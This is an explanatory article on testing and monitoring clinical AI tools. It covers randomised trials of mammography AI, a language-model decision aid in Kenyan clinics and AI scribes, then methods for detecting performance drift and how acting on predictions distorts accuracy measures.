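The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if its rate was no more than 20% higher, a limit known as a non-inferiority margin. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18% higher, is just within that margin. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although ecancer reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

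This is still a good result, since the programme did much less reading without a loss beyond the agreed margin. It applies to one national screening programme and one software version, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The primary outcome also does not show whether fewer women died.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check what the officer enters in the record. It displays green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones.

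Penda and OpenAI first tested the tool in a study of about 40,000 visits and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when clinicians had access to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimated that using it throughout Penda would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the company probably wouldn't want its clinicians to work completely without it.

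Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. Their trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

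Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, which is another reason to be cautious about the lower adjusted odds.

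The tool improved the written record. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts more often rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes highly when the officer had used the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

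The experts also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' response to the advice justified in 28.4% of the visits. Patients could therefore have missed much of the possible benefit because officers often didn't follow the advice fully.

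Other explanations are possible. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, and Penda already audited its care regularly, which left less room for improvement. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and they could not exclude a smaller benefit. They warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Note-writing software

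Randomised trials of AI scribes have mostly measured effects on clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial in which 238 outpatient physicians used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. Compared with usual care, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% and DAX reduced it by 1.7%, though the DAX result could easily be chance. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the trial does not establish that Nabla saves more time than DAX. Physicians given a scribe used it in only about a third of visits, and they reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

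Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave another scribe to 66 clinicians in Wisconsin in three randomly ordered waves. After removing extreme values, they found that time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Xi (2026) reports that work exhaustion fell significantly but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The trial is stronger evidence than the before-and-after survey because clinicians still waiting for the scribe served as the comparison group.

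Before that trial began, a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis coding from 79% to 35%. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a redesigned template and more training restored it. A team that had tested only the scribe's transcripts would have missed the problem.

Mass General Brigham reports that a later study found modest reductions in documentation time, which the researchers thought were unlikely to explain all of the fall in clinician burnout. Neither randomised trial was designed to show whether better-rested clinicians or AI-drafted notes made patients healthier.

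### Software that changes faster than trials

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials suit AI poorly because developers may replace the model before the results appear. Clinical standards can also change during a trial. For instance, international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis in 2016, and a trial measuring sepsis at the time would have had to deal with a change in its outcome.

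Much of the delay in MASAI came from the long follow-up, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. Trials with faster outcomes can be much shorter. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, and the comparison of DAX and Nabla lasted two months.

Hospitals can keep up with updates by randomising the rollout of each new version. A hospital network could give the update to half its clinics, chosen at random, and leave the old version running in the others for a month. This requires the supplier to keep both versions available and to announce changes. Afshar and Baumann had no such guarantee, and warned that the supplier could update the scribe without notice, so the product in week 15 might differ from the one in week 2.

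A platform trial makes this arrangement permanent. It uses one master protocol, and researchers add or drop treatments as results come in. Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026) explain in *Adaptive platform trials* that separate trials duplicate infrastructure and compete for the same patients. Fosset and colleagues propose treating each model version as a treatment. A new version would join the trial after passing a silent test, and older versions would leave.

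Both approaches save set-up time, but neither removes the need for patients. A standard formula gives the approximate number required in each group:

n = D × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. D accounts for patients of the same clinician having similar outcomes. With D = 1.5, as in the Kenyan trial, the totals for both groups are as follows.

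| Fall in treatment failure | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| From 2.0% to 1.0% | About 7,000 |
| From 2.0% to 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| From 2.0% to 1.8% | About 219,000 |

Comparing two versions of a system tends to require more patients than comparing a system with no system, because the difference between versions is usually smaller. Monthly randomised rollouts could measure common events, such as how often staff follow an alert or how quickly patients receive antibiotics, but they could not establish whether each version changes the rate of deaths or hospital admissions. Simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, even for a single version.

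### Whether evidence carries over to the next version

Few hospitals can repeat a large trial for every update, so they need to know how much of the old evidence still applies. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reuse some of this evidence for risk scores. Researchers run the new version on the records of patients from the old trial. If both versions flag a patient as high risk, that patient's result can count towards the new trial. They then recruit mainly patients whom only the new version flags. In a simulated series of breast screening trials, this reduced recruitment by 46.6%.

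The saving depends on how often the two models agree, which the team measured with real patient data.

| Older and newer model | Same prediction target? | Share of newer model's top 5% that the older model also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography: ImgOnly DL and Mirai | Yes | 46.6% |
| Mammography: AI-Density and Mirai | No | 2.5% |
| Heart tracing: ResNet and S4-ECG | Yes | 49.6% |
| Heart tracing: SEER and S4-ECG | No | 14.2% |
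| Sepsis: GRU-Dynamic and GRU-Full | Yes | 64.8% |
| Sepsis: LSTM-Full and GRU-Full | Yes | 52.3% |

Even when two models predicted the same outcome, the older one had not flagged 35% to 53% of the patients whom the newer one flagged. A trial of the older model provides little evidence about whether acting on the score helps those patients. These pairs mostly differed in design or inputs, so a minor update might agree with the older model more often. Agreement also rises when a hospital flags more than the top 5% of patients.

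In the version of the method that Nercessian and colleagues focus on, the trial measures the benefit of treatment only among patients whom the new model flags. An update could therefore pass the trial but make care less safe by no longer flagging some patients who benefited from treatment. The team notes that old data can also help compare the two models directly, and a hospital concerned about missed cases would need that comparison.

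Reusing old results also requires that patients, outcomes and treatment have stayed much the same, and that clinicians follow the model's recommendations in both trials. The red alerts in Kenya show that clinicians can fall far short of this. Reusing results is harder still for language models because they produce text, and two versions can give different advice about the same patient even when neither raises a flag.

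A better model might not have changed the Kenyan result much, because the experts already considered most of the red-alert advice from the trial's model, GPT-4o, sound, and officers fully followed it in fewer than one in five visits. OpenAI reported that a later model, o3, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, so Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. But higher test scores are weak evidence that patients will benefit unless the new version also changes how clinicians respond.

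## Detecting that performance has changed

A trial shows whether a system helped patients while the trial ran. A hospital that keeps using the system afterwards needs to notice if the results get worse, preferably before many patients are harmed. This is difficult because results vary by chance from month to month and some real changes are harmless.

### Three kinds of drift

A model uses a patient's recorded data, X, to predict an outcome, Y. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of these data across patients, P(X), in how common the outcome is, P(Y), or in the chance of the outcome for a patient with given data, P(Y∣X).

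| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Readmission example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | The hospital starts admitting older patients, whose risk at each age is as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | Readmissions become rarer, but the patients who return look as they did before |
| Concept drift | P(Y∣X) | P(X) | A new home-nursing service keeps heart failure patients out of hospital |

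Suppose the readmission rate falls from 15% to 10% through label shift, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 1,000 discharged patients, the model now flags 60 correctly and 180 incorrectly, and its positive predictive value (PPV) drops from 34.6% to 25%. Its predicted risks are also too high. By Bayes' rule, a patient the model scores at 30% now has a true risk of about 21%, so label shift changes P(Y∣X) too.

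Whether this drift is harmful depends on how many wasted calls nurses will accept for each useful one. They now make three, up from 1.9. If they will accept four, the calls are still worth making. If they will accept only two, the calls were just worthwhile before and no longer are.

Covariate shift can be harmless too. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. This shift needs no alarm, because the training data contained many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. A shift towards patients older than any in the training data would be dangerous, as would a new microbe that caused especially severe illness in children.

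Equipment can also cause drift. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. They describe a breast screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI had not changed. They also caution that a fall in accuracy does not prove concept drift, since the other two kinds of drift can also reduce accuracy.

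### Two models during the pandemic

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses a model to estimate a cancer patient's chance of dying within 180 days. If the estimate reaches 10%, the software prompts the oncologist to discuss the patient's wishes for treatment and the end of life. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined 237,336 visits in 2019 and 2020.

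| Measure | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged as high risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Visits with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Sensitivity, using each patient's first visit | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity, using a random visit | 71.5% | 59.8% |

The patients' ages, other illnesses and death rates hardly changed, but the patients had fewer blood tests. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without recent tests and 14.0% for visits with them. Before the pandemic, a lack of tests was probably a sign that a patient was fairly well. During the pandemic, some very ill patients also stayed away, so a lack of tests became a less reliable sign of health. Both P(X) and P(Y∣X) had probably changed.

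Some common measures would have missed this. According to *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the published version of the study, calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. The harm came from fewer patients reaching the fixed 10% threshold. The share of visits flagged can be measured without labels, so charting it could have shown the problem in spring 2020. Sensitivity takes another 180 days to measure.

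Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the model got 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. That figure is probably the fall in visits flagged, since sensitivity fell by 12 to 17 points. Parikh told the reporter that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Scores began to return to normal in late 2020.

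A second case closely resembles the readmission example. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients a year for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared scores from 2016 with scores from 2020. Among the highest-scoring tenth of patients, PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, with no notable change in sensitivity.

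Over the same period, the share of patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 levels, this alone would have lowered PPV to about 14.9%, more than four-fifths of the actual fall. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, and the drift was no smaller. A hospital that replaced the model because its PPV had fallen could therefore have spent a lot of money and gained little.

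### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

Feng and colleagues borrow two terms from industrial quality control. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a stable process, and special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change. With 260 flagged patients a month and a true PPV of 34.6%, the measured PPV will usually fall between 29% and 40%, even if nothing has changed.

Testing each month's PPV against the original and raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 produces frequent false alarms. If performance has not changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is 46% in a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 95% in five years. A hospital that tested ten measures this way would have about six false alarms a year.

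Checking more often makes this worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a 5% test to streams of grades that one language model had given to another's answers, repeating it after every new observation without any correction. In streams where nothing had changed, the test raised false alarms in 75% of those from one dataset and 67% of those from another. In the streams that did change, some of its apparent detections were alarms raised before the change.

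### The CUSUM chart, step by step

A control chart tracks a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from one patient to the next instead of starting again each month.

The chart is designed to detect a change chosen in advance, here the fall in PPV from 34.6% to 25%. For each flagged patient, it divides the probability of the observed result at the new PPV by its probability at the old PPV, then takes the logarithm.

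Not readmitted: ln(0.75 / 0.654) = +0.137

Readmitted: ln(0.25 / 0.346) = −0.325

A patient who stays at home is slightly more likely under the lower PPV, so the sum rises a little. A readmission counts against the lower PPV and reduces the sum by more. The chart adds these scores but never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here wₜ is the score of patient t, and Sₜ is the sum after that patient. The first six patients might look like this.

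| Flagged patient | Readmitted? | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +0.137 | 0.137 |
| 2 | No | +0.137 | 0.274 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.325 | 0 (instead of −0.051) |
| 4 | No | +0.137 | 0.137 |
| 5 | No | +0.137 | 0.274 |
| 6 | No | +0.137 | 0.412 |

If the sum had no floor at zero, a good year would push it far below zero, and a later deterioration would first have to bring it back up.

While the PPV is still 34.6%, the average score is 0.654 × 0.137 − 0.346 × 0.325, or about −0.023, so the sum keeps returning to zero. Once the PPV falls to 25%, the average score is 0.75 × 0.137 − 0.25 × 0.325, or about +0.0215, and the sum tends to climb. With an illustrative limit of 4, a steady climb from zero would take 4 / 0.0215, or roughly 190 flagged patients. The average number needed is actually about 150, because the floor limits how far chance runs of readmissions can lower the sum.

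The limit determines both the number of false alarms and the detection delay. The values below are approximate averages, assuming 260 flagged patients a month before the fall and 240 after it.

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 870 patients (3 months) | 100 patients (13 days) |
| 4 | 2,600 patients (10 months) | 150 patients (19 days) |
| 5 | 7,500 patients (29 months) | 195 patients (24 days) |
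| 6 | 21,000 patients (6.7 years) | 240 patients (30 days) |

Raising the limit by one adds about 46 patients to the delay but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, so a slightly higher limit is usually worth the delay. A limit of 4 would give false alarms more often than a 5% monthly test, which gives one every 20 months on average. A limit of 5 gives one every 29 months and still detects the fall in under four weeks. In both cases the hospital must also wait 30 days for each patient's label, so the real delay is closer to eight weeks.

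The chart takes longer to detect smaller changes. With a limit of 4, it would signal a decline to a PPV of 31% after about 600 flagged patients on average, or two to three months, compared with 150 patients for the fall to 25%. If the hospital considers such a decline harmless, these alarms are a nuisance, and they come more than four times as often as when nothing has changed. If it wants to detect the decline sooner, it needs a second chart designed for a smaller fall.

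An alarm shows that the PPV has probably fallen, but not why. Feng and colleagues recommend that clinicians, developers and statisticians look for the cause together, using a diagram that groups possible causes by type. Here, a chart of the overall readmission rate would show that readmissions had become rarer. Other methods compare the original model with one refitted to recent patients, which isolates changes in P(Y∣X). The nurses' calls may also have prevented some readmissions, and checking for this requires a chart corrected for the effects of treatment.

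*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a monitor for lenders that deliberately ignores the overall rate. If 100 patients were readmitted in a month, such a monitor would take that number as given and check only whether they were the patients with high scores. It would not detect a uniform fall in readmissions, but it could detect that the model had become worse at ranking patients.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

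With any of the limits in the table, a CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some newer methods cap the chance of ever raising one, even if staff check after every patient for years.

One way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that the model still works. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each flagged patient. If the patient is not readmitted, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.75 / 0.654, or 1.147. If the patient is readmitted, it is multiplied by 0.25 / 0.346, or 0.722. As long as the PPV is 34.6%, the bet is fair:

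0.654 × 1.147 + 0.346 × 0.722 = 1

A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the starting money by c, a limit known as Ville's inequality (1939). A hospital can apply this by betting hypothetical money that performance has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If it starts with 1 unit and raises an alarm at 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process.

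The guarantee slows detection because the logarithm of the gambler's money is the CUSUM's sum without the floor, so it keeps falling while the model works well. If the model works well for the first 1,000 flagged patients, the logarithm falls to about −23. If the PPV then drops to 25%, the gambler has to win back these losses and more, which takes about 1,200 patients, or five months. Restarting the bet at intervals shortens the delay, but simple restarts limit only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

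More elaborate betting strategies can reduce this drawback. In the *Who Drifted* experiments, an e-process kept false alarms within its limit and detected every kind of change tested when it had enough reference cases. A classical chart related to the CUSUM also controlled false alarms but missed a subtle change. The experiments used graded text, so they don't show how the methods compare on hospital data.

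Conformal test martingales apply the betting idea without assuming a particular PPV. The monitor measures how far each prediction was from the outcome and ranks that error among the errors for earlier patients. If only 3 of 99 earlier errors were larger, the new patient gets a p-value of about 0.04. When nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes money on average. If large errors become more common, so do small p-values, and a gambler who bets on small values tends to make money.

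A standard conformal martingale also raises an alarm for harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues' method, WATCH, addresses this by giving more weight to earlier patients who resemble the current ones. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the inputs haven't shifted, the likely cause is a change in P(Y∣X). In simulations of the three sepsis scenarios, WATCH adapted to the younger patients without an alarm and raised one in both harmful cases.

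Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that conformal methods do not separate covariate shift from concept drift, an objection that WATCH at least partly answers. Their other objection is harder to answer. The standard guarantee requires that the order of the patients carries no information, but the mix of hospital patients changes with flu season, and patients at one site tend to resemble each other. The CUSUM and e-process calculations above also treat patients as independent, so clusters of similar patients could make false alarms more common than the table suggests.

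### Separate tests for changed data and worse performance

Dolin and colleagues mainly argue that whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped are different questions that need separate tests. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their proposal covers predictive models but not language models, which a vendor can also change without notice.

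The first test asks whether the data have the same distribution as before:

H₀: P_before = P_now, against H₁: P_before ≠ P_now

The second concerns a performance measure M, such as sensitivity, and a largest tolerable loss τ that clinicians choose:

H₀: M_before − M_now ≤ τ, against H₁: M_before − M_now > τ

In their scheme, a significant result in the first test leads to the second. If performance has dropped, staff look for the patient groups most affected. One variant of the second test compares current performance with a fixed minimum, which suits a safety limit. Another variant checks whether errors have moved from one kind of patient to another, because average performance can stay the same while one group does worse.

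Separating the two tests is useful because the first tends to be too sensitive and the second not sensitive enough. With data from five million veterans, the first would detect changes far too small to matter. The second needs labels, and a single hospital may have few of them. Suppose the readmission model's sensitivity was 60% and the hospital tolerates a loss of 5 points. In a month with 100 readmissions, the measured sensitivity would have to fall below about 47% for the breach to be statistically significant. The test would usually miss a true fall to 50% that month, even though this is twice the tolerable loss.

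Both performance tests assume that the model is acceptable until the data show otherwise. A non-significant result may therefore mean only that there were too few patients, although Dolin and colleagues write that such testing can demonstrate sustained performance. To demonstrate safety, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses and reject the claim that the loss exceeds τ. The MASAI mammography trial did this with its non-inferiority margin. The reversed test needs enough patients to succeed, so a small hospital would learn that it cannot yet show that the system is safe.

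### Monitoring without labels

Labels can take months, so several methods try to estimate performance without them. One group uses the model's own confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a simple version, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022).

Suppose a classifier was right on 900 of 1,000 labelled scans. The method finds the confidence level that the classifier exceeded on exactly 900 of those scans. If the classifier exceeds that level on only 840 of the next 1,000 unlabelled scans, its estimated accuracy is 84%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, most of them not medical, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

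Confidence-based monitoring fails when a model is confidently wrong. At Penn, patients without recent blood tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, which amounts to about 98% confidence that such a patient would survive. A confidence-based monitor would have rated these predictions among the most reliable, and its estimate of accuracy could have risen as the model missed more of the patients who died.

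A second approach compares the model with other models. Radiologists at Stanford built the Ensemble Monitoring Model to check commercial software that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans. It consists of five models trained for the same task and needs no access to the commercial product's inner workings. The radiologist can have more confidence in a result when all five agree with the product, and should take a closer look when most disagree.

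Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested it on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared product.

| Agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Disagreement is informative, since the product was wrong about four times as often when at least one model disagreed. But the monitor gave no warning about 138 of the product's 592 errors (23%), because it was wrong too. Fang and colleagues stress that these shared errors occurred in only about 4% of scans. Most of the 138 scans showed either very subtle bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, which probably caused all six models to err for the same reason.

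The team also calculated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists corrected the product's errors on scans that the monitor marked as doubtful. A false alarm here is a scan that the monitor marked as doubtful but the product had read correctly.

| Scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: accuracy gain / false alarms | Product reports no bleed: accuracy gain / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
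| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

The warnings helped most when bleeds were rare and the product reported one, because many of those reports were wrong. They helped least when bleeds were rare and the product reported none. A hospital might still want warnings in the second case, because a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary second look. No radiologists used the monitor in this calculation, and in practice some would overlook or dismiss its warnings.

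Building such a monitor requires many labelled scans. The Stanford team trained theirs on up to 18,370 and found that the benefit of more scans levelled off after about 10,000, although their later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), puts this point at about a quarter of the full dataset. The brief also reports that the monitor performed unevenly across sexes, age groups and racial groups. A hospital could plot the rate of agreement on a control chart to look for drift, but a new scanner might cause the five models and the product to err together.

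### Why no label-free method can detect every change

However good the software, none of these methods can detect a change in performance that leaves the records and scores unchanged. Suppose a new heart failure drug halves readmissions among the patients whom the readmission model flags. Their records at discharge look exactly as before, so the model produces the same scores and flags the same 260 patients, but the PPV has fallen from 34.6% to 17.3%. A monitor that uses only records and scores receives the same data with or without the drug, so it must produce the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

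Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data reveal a model's accuracy only if they also determine P(Y∣X), which the hospital doesn't know. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, it gives a more precise picture of the inputs but cannot show which of the possible labels go with them.

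A hospital can estimate a model's performance without labels if it assumes a particular kind of drift, but the choice of assumption can determine the result. For example, if the share of patients whom the readmission model flags falls from 26% to 24%, different assumptions can lead to different estimates of its performance.

| Assumption | Explanation of the fall | Estimated PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Readmissions fell from 15% to 10% | 25% |
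| Covariate shift | Fewer patients of the kind the model flags, each with the same risk as before | 34.6% |

The same observation fits both rows, and staff need labels to tell which is right. Label-free monitoring is still useful as an early warning, as the falling number of flags at Penn shows, and it can help staff decide which cases to label first. In the Stanford data, a reviewer would find about 35 errors in 100 scans on which the models disagreed, compared with about 20 in 100 random scans. The hospital would still need to label a random sample of the other scans to find errors on which all the models agreed.

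### Rare harms

Some of the worst harms are too rare for any of these methods to detect quickly. If a harm has not occurred in n independent cases, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This approximation, called the rule of three, fits the earlier example, in which a hospital needed 59 emergencies without a miss to rule out a 5% miss rate. A hospital that reviews 300 cases and finds no serious error can rule out only rates above about 1%. For a system that advises 100,000 patients a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 serious errors a year.

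| Highest rate to rule out | Cases needed if no harm occurs | Cases needed if one harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Only cases in which the harm could have happened are relevant. To check for missed emergencies, the hospital must count emergencies rather than all triage conversations, and 3,000 conversations may include only 150 emergencies.

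Detecting an increase takes even longer. Suppose a harm doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000 cases. A CUSUM designed for exactly this change, again with a limit of 4, would gain about 0.00039 per case on average and need roughly 10,000 cases to raise an alarm. By then about 20 patients would have been harmed, ten more than at the old rate. Pooling data from several hospitals would shorten the wait but would not reduce the number of cases needed.

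A hospital that has set a safety limit for a rare harm can't rely on a chart alone. It should also investigate each serious event as soon as staff report it, because a single case can reveal a fault, such as a missing laboratory code, that would take thousands of cases to show up in a rate.

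## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

The control charts in the previous section compare each prediction with what later happened to the patient. But hospitals use prediction models to change what happens. When a nurse's call prevents a predicted readmission, the prediction appears on the chart as an error.

Performativity is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject and describes two forms. A self-defeating prediction, which the paper calls self-negating, leads to care that prevents the outcome. A self-fulfilling prediction leads to decisions that cause the outcome, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts that the patient will die.

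Machine-learning theory normally assumes that the data stay the same whatever a model predicts. When people act on the predictions, the data come to depend on the model, and its average error becomes the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z for a patient's data and outcome, ℓ for the error on that patient, and D(θ) for the distribution of patients that results from using the model. A model can have a low performative risk because it predicts well or because people make its predictions come true, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

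### A score that looks worse because it works

Suppose the nurses' calls prevent a third of the readmissions among flagged patients and have no effect on anyone else.

| Per 1,000 discharges | No calls | Calls to flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who stay at home | 170 | 200 |
| Unflagged patients who return | 60 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 34.6% | 23.1% |
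| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 77.3% |
| Net benefit at p = 20% | 47.5 | 10 |

Thirty fewer patients return to hospital, yet all four performance measures get worse. The previous section's CUSUM chart, with its limit of 4, would raise an alarm after about 120 flagged patients, which takes about two weeks, plus the 30-day wait for labels. If the hospital responded by switching off the score, it would have 30 more readmissions a month. If it cut the nurses' hours instead, the PPV would return to 34.6% and the chart would show a recovery.

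The readmission rate among unflagged patients can help distinguish successful calls from label shift. In the earlier example of label shift, readmissions became rarer for everyone. The PPV fell to 25%, much as it does here, but the readmission rate among unflagged patients also fell, from 8.1% to 5.3%. Here that rate stays at 8.1%. However, a new drug that helped only the flagged patients would produce the same pattern as successful calls.

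The same readmission score can also help make its own prediction come true, because emergency doctors who know that a patient once had a high score may be quicker to admit that patient again.

### A score that looks better because it does harm

A hypothetical mortality score flags 200 of 1,000 intensive care patients as likely to die. If all 1,000 received full treatment, 120 of the flagged patients and 80 of the other 800 would die. Doctors withdraw treatment from 100 of the flagged patients, and all 100 die, although 40 of them would have survived with treatment.

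| | Everyone treated | Treatment withdrawn from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among flagged patients | 120 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Deaths among other patients | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| PPV | 60% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 66.7% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94.7% |

Every measure in the table has improved, although 40 more people have died. Survival is not the only thing that matters to doctors and families, who also have good reasons to withdraw treatment, such as the patient's own wishes. But nobody could tell from these accuracy figures whether the decisions were right.

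Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when using an accurate prediction model can harm patients and make its predictions come true. In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

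In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. If the new policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, 20 fewer patients survive six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the groups widens from 20 to 40 percentage points.

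Whether a change in AUC is a good or bad sign therefore depends on who received the treatment before and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this table for a simple case, in which staff previously treated either everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups.

| Who now receives treatment | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
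| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The nurses' calls belong in the first row and the radiotherapy policy in the last. In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even though the treatments helped patients on average, so the problem isn't limited to unusual treatments.

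Calibration gives no better protection. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was well calibrated on past data and remains so in use, then either staff treated the same patients as before or the treatment had no effect on the patients for whom the decision changed. If the readmission score still predicted the flagged patients' risk correctly after the calls began, the calls would have had no effect on readmissions.

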